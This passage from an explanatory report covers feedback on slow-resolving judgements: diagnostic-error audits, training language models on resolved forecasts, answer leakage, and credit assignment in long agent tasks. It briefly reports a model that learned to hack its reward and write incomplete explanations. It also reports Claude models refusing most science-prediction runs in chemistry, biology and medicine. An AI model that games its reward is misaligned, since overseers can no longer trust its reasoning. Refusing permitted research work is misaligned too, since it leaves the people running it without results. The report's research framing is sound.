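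Doctors can also audit themselves with *Calibrate Dx* (2022), a guide from the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. The doctor picks an area of practice, selects some past cases and reviews each with a 13-item questionnaire about how the diagnosis was made. The doctor then discusses the cases with a trusted colleague, and the agency recommends ending with a plan for improvement.

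Singh suggests starting with five cases, such as a doctor's last five readmissions or last five diagnoses of pneumonia. Reviewing readmissions is likely to turn up mistakes but can't show how often they happen. Reviewing pneumonia diagnoses can reveal false alarms but not cases of pneumonia that the doctor diagnosed as something else. According to AHRQ, the research organisation RAND was still recruiting clinics in 2025 to try the guide, so doctors could use it for years before there was good evidence on whether it improves diagnosis.

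Another weakness of reviewing old charts is that most don't record how sure the doctor was. A doctor who already knows the outcome may remember doubts they didn't have. To deal with this, Fernandez Branson, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Improving diagnostic performance through feedback*, propose a system called the Diagnosis Learning Cycle. Doctors would record their reasoning and confidence when they make a diagnosis, and the system would later show both alongside the outcome. This would provide the stated probability and the result that a scoring rule needs. The proposal drew on interviews and feedback systems in other fields, and its designers had not yet tested it in clinics.

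### Searching records for missed diagnoses

Hospitals can also search for errors that nobody has reported. An electronic trigger is a rule that scans health records for warning signs, such as a patient's unexpected return to the emergency department soon after going home. Reviewers then read the charts it flags. According to *Two decades of diagnostic safety research*, researchers have used triggers to find missed cancers as well as errors in emergency care.

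A trigger can find only the kinds of error its designers thought of, and only if those errors leave a trace in the records. Mahajan, Singh and colleagues acknowledge in *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers* that their triggers catch a narrow range of errors. Triggers also raise many false alarms. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* proposes filtering the flagged charts in stages. A language model would first extract the diagnoses from doctors' notes, and a second step would drop cases where the earlier symptoms had no plausible link to the later disease.

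The second step uses a method called SPADE, short for Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error. Researchers developed it to estimate how often missed diagnoses harm patients, using routine records of visits and admissions. For stroke, it works like this:

1. Choose a dangerous disease and a symptom that doctors could mistake for something harmless. Dizziness can come from a stroke or from a minor problem in the inner ear.
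2. Look back from everyone admitted with a stroke, and count those whom an emergency department sent home with a harmless explanation for dizziness in the previous 30 days.
3. Estimate how many such visits would have happened anyway, since people who later have strokes also get dizzy for ordinary reasons. An excess over that number suggests missed strokes.
4. Look forward from everyone sent home with the harmless diagnosis, count the strokes in the next 30 days and subtract the number expected by chance.

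Suppose hospitals send home 10,000 people with inner-ear dizziness, and 20 of them are admitted with a stroke within 30 days. If five strokes would be normal in a group like this, the excess is 15, or 0.15% of the people sent home. If the same hospitals admitted 1,000 stroke patients over that period, those 15 would be 1.5% of them. A doctor who sends home 200 dizzy patients a year would have about one such case every three years, so even perfect follow-up would give that doctor very little to learn from.

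*Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department* (Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues, 2014) looked back from stroke admissions in nine US states, using linked records that can reveal a missed stroke even when the patient goes to a different hospital the second time. *Missed acute myocardial infarction in the emergency department* (Sharp, Baecker and colleagues) applied SPADE to heart attacks in a single health system. According to *SPADE Method Quantifies Potential Harm of Misdiagnosis* (2021), 2,874 of the 44,473 heart attack admissions there, or 6.5%, followed an earlier emergency visit. Not all of these were mistakes, since a patient might have come in earlier with a broken wrist, so the method looks for symptoms that appear more often than expected. A separate study looked forward from 4,549 visits in which patients came in with confusion or a disturbance of their body fluids and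 salts and then went home. Within 30 days, 26 of these patients were in hospital with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

SPADE measures harm to patients, which the experiments with practice cases could not do. But it subtracts one total from another, so it can't identify which of the 20 strokes in the example were the 15 that doctors missed. *Automating detection of diagnostic error of infectious diseases using machine learning* also criticizes SPADE's results as hard to interpret for individual patients. A hospital could use SPADE to find out whether it has a problem diagnosing dizziness and whether a new policy helps, but someone would still have to read the charts to give feedback to a particular doctor.

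### Mammograms and later cancers

Breast screening is unusually well suited to feedback. A radiologist reads thousands of similar images, decides for each one whether to recall the woman for more tests, and signs the reading. If she is recalled, the result usually arrives within weeks. US federal rules require mammography facilities to follow up positive mammograms and compare the results with the radiologist's findings.

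Most women with a negative screening result have no further tests, so following up only the positive results would produce the verification bias that misled the pneumonia doctors. Screening programmes can reduce this bias by linking their records to a cancer registry, a database of everyone in a region diagnosed with cancer. The link reveals *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening result and before the next screening is due. An audit can then show each radiologist how many women they recalled, how many of those had cancer, and how many of the women they cleared developed an interval cancer. Interval cancers are a real harm to patients, and the MASAI trial of AI-assisted screening used them as its main outcome.

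An interval cancer is not necessarily a mistake, because some tumours grow quickly and were not visible at screening. Reviewers therefore go back to the original image to see whether the radiologist could have spotted anything. A reviewer who knows the woman had cancer is more likely to see a suspicious shadow, so the test is fairer when her image is mixed with normal ones and the reviewer isn't told which is which.

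Each radiologist also has few interval cancers to count. With two per 1,000 women, someone who reads 3,000 mammograms a year would expect six, and could easily have three one year and nine the next by luck. It takes several years of records to separate skill from luck. A fall in interval cancers also wouldn't prove that the feedback had improved anyone's judgement, because a radiologist can also reduce them by recalling more women, including more healthy ones. Audits therefore need to report recalls and missed cancers together.

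### What randomised trials of feedback found

The largest body of evidence on feedback to health workers comes from *Audit and feedback* (2026), a review of 292 randomised trials by Cochrane, which compiles medical evidence. Its search ended in June 2020. In each trial, researchers measured what health workers did and gave them the results. About half of the trials targeted prescribing and about a third targeted test ordering, so they mostly concern whether doctors followed recommended practice rather than whether their diagnoses were right.

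The typical improvement was small. In the 177 trials that allowed a comparison with no feedback, the median gain was 2.7 percentage points, so a doctor who followed a recommendation with 60 patients in every 100 would follow it with about 63 after feedback. A quarter of the results showed no gain or a decline, and another quarter showed gains of 8.6 points or more. When the reviewers gave more weight to larger trials, the average gain was 6.2 points. Many trials combined feedback with teaching or reminders, and the reviewers judged 39% of all the trials to have a high risk of bias.

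Feedback tended to work better when it covered the individual's own work instead of the team's, and when it compared the person with top performers instead of the average. It also helped if a respected colleague was involved, if the recipient could discuss the results, and if the feedback included a specific plan for improvement. Doctors whose performance was low at the start improved more. Most of these findings come from comparing different trials, which may have differed in other ways. A few trials directly compared forms of feedback, and their results support showing people how they compare with their peers and making the most important problems easy to identify and act on.

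Surprisingly, trials that gave feedback repeatedly had smaller effects. *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods* reports that Cochrane's previous review, of 140 trials, had found the opposite. Researchers may have chosen repeated feedback for habits that were harder to change, which would make it look less effective than it is. Neither review establishes how often doctors should receive feedback.

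### Autopsies lost after consent

All of these programmes depend on somebody establishing the outcome, which may not happen even when a family consents to an autopsy. At the El Paso hospital with the falling autopsy rate, the share of consents that led to an autopsy fell from 52% in 2019 to 8% in 2025. Partida Contreras and colleagues mainly blame badly completed consent forms and staff who wrongly assumed that some deaths were the responsibility of the medical examiner, who investigates suspicious deaths.

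Their figures suggest that bad paperwork was only part of the problem. They rated 84 of the 140 consents from 2023 to 2025 as high quality, but the hospital carried out only 18 autopsies in those years. Even if all 18 autopsies followed high-quality consents, the other 66 high-quality consents didn't lead to one.

The hospital plans to train its residents and involve pathologists earlier. To estimate the benefit, Partida Contreras and colleagues multiplied the share of deaths for which staff obtain consent by the share of consents that lead to an autopsy. In 2025 these were 6.8% and 8.3%, which gives an autopsy rate of about 0.6%. If the training raised them to 10% and 25%, the rate would be 2.5%, and doctors would still get no autopsy findings for 39 out of 40 deaths. The hospital has not yet measured whether the training works.

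### What helped, and what is still missing

The more successful forms of feedback told people about their own work and gave them something to do differently. The interns saw which features of an X-ray to look for, and Stone and Opel's students got advice based on their own graphs. Cochrane's findings on individual data and action plans support this. Recording confidence before revealing the answer was also essential to every experiment that measured calibration. Dx-Connect and SPADE can't measure calibration because they use records that seldom contain a probability.

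There is much less evidence that feedback improves diagnosis in practice. The gains in accuracy and calibration come from short experiments with students and interns, and the one experiment with trainee general practitioners found no benefit. None of these experiments followed patients, so they can't show whether feedback made anyone healthier. None of the experiments with medical cases showed better calibration on difficult cases, where doctors most need to know they might be wrong. Record searches and cancer registries recover some outcomes that doctors would otherwise never see, but they miss patients who recover from an undiagnosed illness or die of one without an autopsy.

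## Can a model be trained on events that have already resolved?

An analyst who asks about inflation in December 2027 has to wait until January 2028 to score the forecast. A developer can avoid the wait by asking about the past, much as teachers gave the medical interns old X-rays with known diagnoses. A language model's parameters stop changing when its training ends, so they contain no information about anything that happened later. The developer picks a date after training ended, shows the model only news published before that date, and asks for the probability of some later event. The developer already knows whether it happened and can score the forecast immediately.

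### How one forecast changes the model

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used this method on Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The *predictor*, the model in training, receives only articles dated before the forecast. The *resolver*, a separate model with fixed parameters, determines from later articles whether the event happened. The resolver never receives the forecast, so the predictor can't raise its reward by writing persuasively. The resolver can still get a fact wrong, and the researchers discarded events it couldn't settle with high confidence.

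For each event, the predictor writes four separate lines of reasoning that each end in a probability. Each forecast's reward is its log score, and the training program subtracts the average of the four rewards from each one. Suppose the forecasts are 50%, 60%, 80% and 90%, and the event happens. The rewards are −0.69, −0.51, −0.22 and −0.11, and their average is −0.38. The table shows the rewards after subtraction, both for this case and for an event that doesn't happen.

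| Forecast | Push if the event happens | Push if it does not | Average push if 60% of such events happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.31 | +0.69 | +0.09 |
| 60% | −0.13 | +0.46 | +0.11 |
| 80% | +0.16 | −0.23 | 0.00 |
| 90% | +0.28 | −0.92 | −0.20 |

When an event happens, training most strongly reinforces the forecast that gave it the highest probability, even if the evidence at the time supported only 60%. Training on that event alone would teach the model to exaggerate. Across many similar events, forecasts of 90% are penalised heavily when the event doesn't happen, so forecasts of 60% score better overall. Training also reinforces all the reasoning that led to a forecast, and Xu et al. (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalise what happened.

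Group relative policy optimisation normally divides each push by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but Turtel and colleagues left this step out. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.23 when the event happens and 0.63 when it doesn't, so dividing by it makes the penalties for failed bold forecasts much smaller relative to the rewards for successful ones. With the division, the average pushes become −0.37, −0.04, +0.27 and +0.13, so the model learns to forecast 80% for events that happen 60% of the time.

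Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derived a general formula for this distortion in *AlphaBet*. For large groups, the probabilities that training aims for can be found by dividing each outcome's true probability by the spread of rewards for that outcome, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. With the spreads above, 0.6/0.23 and 0.4/0.63 rescale to about 80% and 20%. When a question has more than two possible answers, the distortion can also make forecasts too cautious. In their experiments, keeping the division made the model's probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the answer it rated most likely was right, so a developer who tracked only accuracy could miss the problem.

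### What the training achieved

Turtel and colleagues trained a model on 5,120 questions and tested it on 293 from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. Its Brier score fell from 0.247 before training to 0.179 after. Calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, fell from 0.218 to 0.104. The trained model also beat a version of Qwen3 about seven times its size, which had a Brier score of 0.211. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model lowered the Brier score only to 0.239, so the gain from training didn't come from averaging out random variation.

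The untrained model, though, was hardly better than answering 50% to every question, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Some of the improvement may also have come from learning how often the events in such questions happen. If 30% of them happened, for example, a forecaster who always said 30% would score 0.21 without knowing anything about individual events. The researchers all work at Lightning Rod Labs, a company that sells this kind of training, so results from other groups are important.

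In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 745,000 draft questions, then kept the best 52,183. Most earlier work used yes-or-no questions, which reward a guess about half the time. The new questions asked for a name or place (for example, who would become Ukraine's prime minister), and the model also gave the probability *q* that its answer was right.

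Their version of the Brier score gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the probability the model assigns to its answer. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model reports q = p, its expected score is p². Finding an answer with a 10% chance instead of a 5% chance adds only 0.0075 to the expected score, which may be why training on this score alone reduced exploration on hard questions. Rewarding accuracy alone made calibration worse, so the researchers combined the two rewards. Their 8-billion-parameter model matched much larger commercial models on events from May to August 2025, and its calibration also improved on tests unrelated to forecasting.

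Ye and colleagues, at Georgia Tech and Amazon, trained a model to search an archive of dated news for its own evidence and to forecast each event from several earlier dates. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks, and using several dates per event worked better than using one. On later events, the share of questions where the answer the model rated most likely was right rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. The Brier score, on a scale from 0 to 2, improved from 0.731 to 0.626, compared with 0.771 for giving every answer the same probability. The model improved both at finding evidence and at turning it into probabilities.

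### When the answer leaks

These results mean little if the answers were already available to the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways later information can get into a backdated test. The same leaks can spoil training, because they reward the model for recalling the answer or exploiting a clue rather than forecasting.

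The fact that a question has already resolved can reveal its answer. For example, someone in 2021 could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if a test in 2025 includes the question as already resolved, the answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier dataset, and at least 10% in another, revealed their answers this way. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

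Search engines also leak later information, even when results are limited by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to pages dated before the announcement. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize, probably because someone had updated the page. Chandak and colleagues avoided live search by using monthly news archives, and they gave the model only articles from up to a month before each question resolved.

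Developers' stated cutoff dates for a model's knowledge are also unreliable. OpenAI states a cutoff of October 2023 for GPT-4o, and the model responded that it had no information about a meeting between presidents Biden and Xi in November 2023. When Paleka and colleagues gave November as the cutoff in the prompt, it responded with the exact date. They accept that this could have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed the visit in advance, but they conclude that only a model's release date puts a firm limit on its knowledge.

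The training experiments meet that standard to different degrees. The Qwen3 models came out in April 2025 with no official knowledge cutoff. Turtel and colleagues' training forecasts ran from July 2024 to January 2025 and looked no more than several weeks ahead, so nearly all the events had resolved before the release. Their test forecasts began in February 2025. They write that all the training events came after the model's knowledge ended, but the release date isn't enough to confirm this. The untrained model's poor scores suggest that it wasn't just recalling results. Chandak and colleagues also trained on events from before the release but tested only on later ones. Ye and colleagues used a model from July 2025 and took both their training and test events from after its release, so their experiment meets the standard best.

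Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't solve the problem because, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models can't reliably date what they know. The paper proposes splitting the model's reasoning into claims, checking the date of each, and basing the forecast only on those that pass. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) instead estimates how much leakage inflates a model's apparent accuracy. It compares the model's errors on questions that resolved before and after its training ended, using crowd forecasts to adjust for the questions' difficulty.

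Information can also leak between training questions. A model that learns who won a presidential election can work out that the same candidate won their party's primary. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but Paleka and colleagues note that training in date order still doesn't reproduce the task of forecasting further ahead.

### Live tests against expert forecasters

A live test avoids these leaks because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due. Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI systems and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions, and the AI systems cannot see the professionals' forecasts. It scores a team made from the ten best AI systems against the professional team, where zero means the teams did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring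 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), although four of the ten professionals each beat every AI system.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reached a similar conclusion about superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* had still found superforecasters clearly ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has a commercial interest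 because it sells human forecasts, but the institute also acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable over time. The Metaculus result is stronger evidence because the professionals and the AI systems answered the same questions during the same tournament.

These comparisons show that AI systems can forecast about as well as experts, but they don't show that training on past events is the reason. Metaculus reports that the winner of the spring tournament combined news searches with forecasts from general-purpose models. Its developer doesn't mention any special training when describing it.

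### Questions that resolve, and soon

Training questions also need answers that someone can verify. Developers who build them from news reports get mostly questions about events that happened, because newspapers rarely report that nothing changed. Some of these questions are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, such as one Paleka and colleagues cite about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit. Filtering also removes disputed outcomes, so the model gets little practice with cases where people disagree about what happened.

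The method also limits how far ahead a model can be trained to forecast. A clean training question must resolve after the model's release but before the training run, so if a developer trains a model a year after its release, no clean question can have a horizon longer than a year. Turtel and colleagues' questions had horizons of days or weeks, and those in the Metaculus tournaments resolved within months.

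Habits that work for short forecasts can mislead over longer periods. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each month, independently of other months, a forecaster who predicts it won't happen next month will almost always be right. But the chance that it happens at least once in ten years is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70%. A model trained only on short questions could learn that things usually stay the same without learning how small risks add up.

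### Does short-range skill last for years?

There is little direct evidence on long-range forecasting, even for people. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, looked at old long-range forecasts and found that many were too vague to score or depended on information that nobody could get later. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected some that were precise enough, by asking forecasters in 1988 and 1997 about events over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these questions resolved in 2022.

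*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts of which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which would see their borders change. On nuclear weapons, specialists did better than other educated forecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. Over 10 and 25 years, they also clearly beat both a forecast of no change and one that always gave the average frequency of change. On borders, specialists did no better than the others (0.097 and 0.092), and errors grew 2.5 times as fast over time as they did on nuclear weapons.

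These results suggest that some skill can last for decades in subjects where expertise already helps over five years. But the study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status on the nuclear list. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and warn against drawing broad conclusions. The study also tested people who had spent years studying nuclear weapons. Training a model on thousands of unrelated short-term questions might teach it something quite different.

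A good short-range record may also fail to settle disagreements about the distant future. The nuclear specialists gave a lower chance of nuclear war within 25 years than the other forecasters did (11% compared with 18%). They scored better because no war happened, and would have scored worse if one had broken out before 2007. Over 100 years, the two groups gave almost the same answer (40% and 42%), so knowing which group had the better record doesn't help with the longer forecast.

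In a newer tournament, held in 2022, superforecasters and subject experts forecast long-term risks to humanity, along with some nearer events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Those scores are therefore no reason to trust one group over the other about the longer term.

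### Finished research as training material

Researchers also have to judge which ideas will work before they have results. Published papers record how thousands of these ideas turned out, and a developer can train a model on them in the same way as on old news articles.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to predict which of two competing ideas from AI papers had done better on a set of benchmarks. They trained it on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. On 1,585 pairs that included newer ideas, it picked the winner 77% of the time, compared with little better than chance without the training.

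Twenty-five experts also judged 45 pairs, with five voting on each. The experts got 48.9% right and the model 64.4%, a difference of seven pairs. The model's accuracy on unpublished projects was 63.6%. Unpublished projects are a fairer test of how it would do on new proposals, because journals and conferences tend to publish ideas that worked.

Predicting which idea won was easier than explaining why. Training GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning, filtered to cases where it had predicted correctly, brought its accuracy back down to about 48%. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports better results with examples of reasoning from a stronger model and from papers. Its small model reached 77.1% when it gave only an answer and 71.35% when it reasoned first, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.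 When the model was trained by trial and error without those examples, it learned to hack the reward and wrote incomplete explanations, so a right prediction is weak evidence that the reasoning behind it is sound.

Models can also learn from past experiments without any change to their parameters. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected records of 2,653 AI experiments and put some of them in the prompt of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. They asked the model how much each new experiment would improve a system, then measured the correlation between its ranking of the experiments and their ranking by actual improvement. Records from the same type of experiment raised the average correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. Records from other model-training projects raised it from 0.63 to 0.73.

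In one project, asking the model to reason much longer raised the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records raised it to 0.89 even with little reasoning. The predictions also improved decisions. When an AI research system could run only 24 experiments, starting with records from the same project made its best improvement 15.8% larger.

Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because the same experiment can give different results when repeated. *TasteVal* (2026) estimated this error by repeating 24 AI experiments nine times each with new random starting points. On its scale, a perfect forecaster would have an error of about 0.21, while predicting the best score so far gives 0.56. A developer who rewards predictions based on a single run of each experiment partly rewards luck.

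Laboratory science has been harder to predict. *SciPredict* (2026) tested models on 405 recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Some models beat human experts, but the models were right only about 20% of the time no matter how confident they were, so a scientist couldn't use their confidence to decide which experiments to skip.

*Science Prediction Universe* (2026) tests newer models on laboratory results that stay hidden until each model has committed to a prediction, so the models can't look them up. Safety refusals complicate the comparison. Two Claude models refused to finish most of their runs, mainly in chemistry, biology and medicine, which left only 28 tasks that all 13 model set-ups completed.

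## How can a late result be traced to the decisions that caused it?

When a forecast resolves, its score applies to a single decision, but most slow work is a chain of decisions with one result at the end. A model that runs a research project might choose a question, collect data, fix dozens of bugs and write a paper, then receive a single mark for the paper. Learning from that mark requires working out which choices led to it, which is known as the credit assignment problem.

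### Why one final score teaches so little

When the only reward comes at the end, group relative policy optimisation assigns the same credit to every action in a run, so it penalises the good decisions in a failed run as much as the bad ones.

Suppose a project needs 20 decisions, the model gets each one right 90% of the time, and any mistake ruins the project. Only 12% of attempts succeed. Even when the model gets the first decision right, a later mistake ruins the project 86% of the time, and training then makes the right first decision less likely. Over many attempts, training still favors right decisions, but only slightly. After a right first decision, the average push toward repeating it is about +0.01, while each individual push is either −0.12 or +0.88, so the model needs a great many attempts to learn that the decision was right.

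The average that the program subtracts can also be a poor baseline in long runs. A model that has just made a successful search is much more likely to answer correctly than it was at the start, but the program still compares its result with the average for the whole task. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, found that this mismatch can grow large as the number of turns increases. In extreme cases, subtracting the average adds more noise than it removes.

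*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) found that 39% to 47% of training attempts in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, were partial successes that got the same zero reward as complete failures. The model succeeded on 76.7% of chores that take at most four steps and on 53.5% of those that take more than seven.

Longer tasks may also need harder reasoning. To separate the effects of length and difficulty, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built tasks for *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* that followed the same rules and needed the same reasoning but differed in the number of actions. Length alone made training severely unstable. According to the paper's lay summary, it helped to let the model combine several steps into one action or to break the goal into subgoals. The researchers tested this on Sudoku, the sliding-block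 puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation.

Models trained on the shorter tasks could often handle longer ones without more training, so a developer might be able to train a model on short projects and use it on long ones. But a long puzzle mostly repeats the moves of a short one, whereas a year-long project can raise problems that never come up in a week-long one.

### A long wait and a long chain

A long wait for a result is a different problem from a long chain of decisions. Suppose a lender makes 100 loans a month and learns after a year whether each borrower has repaid. By the time the first results arrive, the lender has made 1,200 loans under an untested rule. But each loan has its own result, and after the first year, 100 more results arrive each month. If borrowers keep behaving the same way, the delay mainly means about a year of uninformed lending. If the economy changes, the lender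 will always be learning from loans made a year earlier.

A computer can play a game of chess against itself in seconds, but the game still has dozens of moves and only one result to judge them by. A developer can run more games so that the noise averages out. More computers would not help a lender, because they can't make borrowers repay sooner.

In many slow projects, results arrive late and are too few for the noise to average out. By the time a result arrives, the developer has often retrained the model, so the result may reward or punish choices the current model would no longer make.

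### When a score at the end is enough

In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) worked out when a learner can manage with only the total reward at the end of each run. Their main result depends on *coverability*, written C. Suppose the learner practises on one fixed mix of situations and actions for each step of a task. Some strategies will meet certain combinations of situation and action more often than the mix does. C is the largest ratio between those two frequencies across all the strategies the learner might adopt, using the mix that makes this largest ratio as small as possible. If C is small, one practice mix prepares the learner for whatever any of those strategies would run into.

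With a suitable class of models, the number of runs their method needs grows in proportion to C × H³/ε², where H is the number of steps and ε is how far the learner may fall short of the best strategy. This is only about H times the number guaranteed for a comparable method that sees a reward after every step, so a 20-step task would need roughly 20 times as many runs with end-only feedback, ignoring constants and logarithms. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for learning from stored data that cover the task well, and suggests that when step-by-step feedback does better in practice, it is probably because of a weakness in current algorithms.

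If a task has too many possible situations to cover, the learner has to assume that rewards follow some formula and estimate its unknowns. Chen and colleagues constructed a two-step task of this kind with *d* unknowns. A learner that sees the reward for each step needs about d²/ε² runs, where ε is the acceptable error. If it sees only the total reward, then whatever algorithm it uses, the number of runs it needs grows at least as fast as e^(cd), where c is a constant. Doubling d multiplies the first number by four but squares the exponential.

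The difficulty comes from adding the two rewards together, not from the length of the chain, which has only two steps. Chen and colleagues show that learning from the total is as hard as a search in which almost every choice earns the same reward and only choices very close to the right one earn more.

Nobody knows how to calculate C for a language model working on an open-ended project, so a developer can't use the theory to determine whether final scores will be enough for a particular project. The theory does show that rewarding each step isn't always necessary.

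### Judging actions once the ending is known

One way to get more from a final score is to look back at each action with knowledge of the ending. Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, published in October, do this with probabilities that the model already provides:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same task (eight in the experiments with the smaller model).
2. For each action, the training program calculates how probable the model found it at the time. It then adds the final observation to the prompt and calculates the probability of the same action again.
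3. The program divides the second probability by the first. A ratio above 1 means that the action looks more plausible once the ending is known.
4. It divides each ratio by the average for that attempt and multiplies the attempt's reward by the result.
5. It compares these adjusted rewards between actions taken from the same situation, and adds the result to the usual push for the whole attempt.

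Suppose a successful attempt has two actions. Knowing the ending raises the probability of the first from 20% to 40% and leaves the second at 90%. Dividing each action's hindsight probability by its original probability gives ratios of 2 and 1, so the first action gets twice as much weight. Without the division, the second would get more weight because it was already likely. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the model succeeded 79.4% of the time with the ratio, 75.8% with the hindsight probability alone and 73.8% with no hindsight.

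On ALFWorld, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 96.4% with RELACE, compared with 77.9% when every action in a run received the same training signal. But Chakrabarti and Indurthi took the figures for competing methods from other papers. On WebShop, the best competitor reached 78.7%, and the gap between it and RELACE was well within the variation between training runs.

RELACE's ratios also can't show where a failed attempt went wrong. A failed attempt has a reward of zero, so multiplying it by any weight still gives zero. An action in a failed attempt gets extra blame only if another attempt did better from the same situation.

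Chakrabarti and Indurthi describe their weights as measures of relevance, not cause. If a project manager hires a consultant because a project is already in trouble and the project then fails, the hiring looks very plausible in hindsight, but it didn't cause the failure. Reviewers of old mammograms have a similar problem when they know the woman had cancer.

Jiang and colleagues' method, from July 2026, can give credit to good steps in failed attempts. It converts each action and its context into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for actions that have similar intentions. Two differently worded searches for the name of the US president, for example, count as almost the same action. Actions then score higher the more they resemble those in successful attempts. A model with 7 billion parameters trained this way answered about 44% of questions correctly across seven sets of search questions,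 compared with 39.5% when each run was scored only as a whole.

Jiang and colleagues also trained a smaller model without the final rewards, using only scores based on a stored collection of successful attempts, and it did only slightly worse. For slow work, this suggests that a developer could wait for the outcomes of one batch of projects, then use them to train on many more. But somebody still has to check the first batch, and similarity to past successes is a poor guide when a new project calls for a different approach.

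Assigning credit more finely to individual actions can also do harm. If only one attempt tries an unusual action and then succeeds by luck, the action looks excellent. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) gives less weight to actions with so little evidence. With a small model, this raised success rates by 5.2 percentage points on ALFWorld and 7.3 on WebShop, compared with a method without the correction. But it works only if different attempts keep reaching the same situations, as they often do in a simulated kitchen, and this rarely happens in a research project.

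### A simulated business with delayed consequences

A developer with a simulator can save its state at one moment and restart from there several times. If every run has the same history and the same chance events, any differences in outcome must come from the decisions made after the restart.

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduces SMB Bench, a simulator in which a model buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler over 90 days. Each morning the model starts a new conversation with access to the business's records, suppliers' prices and its own notes. It orders stock and decides whether to protect customers against short deliveries by automatically buying missing goods locally at about 2.5 times the wholesale price. The model gets one score, at the end, based on how much the value of the business has changed.

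The model's mistakes take time to show. When shelves are empty, the lost sales are hard to see because the records don't include shoppers who left with nothing. Emergency purchases use up cash that the business needs for later stock. In some versions of the simulation, restaurants and caterers that receive short deliveries reduce their later orders, and three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short cut the volume by two-thirds.

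Each of six businesses has three versions: a normal one, one in which customers react to short deliveries, and one in which the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from Day 21. All three look identical on the first morning, so the model has to learn from what happens. Bansal and colleagues ran 16 models three times on each of the 18 tasks, and 859 of the 864 runs produced a valid score.

| Buyer | Average change in business value over the quarter |
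|---|---|
| Program that knows the future | +$16,923 |
| Program based on wholesalers' practices | +$10,795 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +$7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | +$7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | +$7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | +$6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna (lowest of the 16 models) | −$8,667 |

The fixed rule orders enough from the cheapest supplier to meet expected demand plus a small buffer. Only three models beat it on average, and none did so in every run.

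Bansal and colleagues then checked whether nine of the models had understood what was going wrong. Customers reacted to short deliveries in 323 quarters, and the models wrote down the link between those deliveries and falling orders in 69 of them (21.4%). They also protected all six customers within three mornings of writing it down in only 12 of the 323 quarters (3.7%). Grok 4.7 recorded the link in 26 quarters but didn't act in time in any of them. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed outside demand on Day 33 and didn't turn on protection until Day 71.

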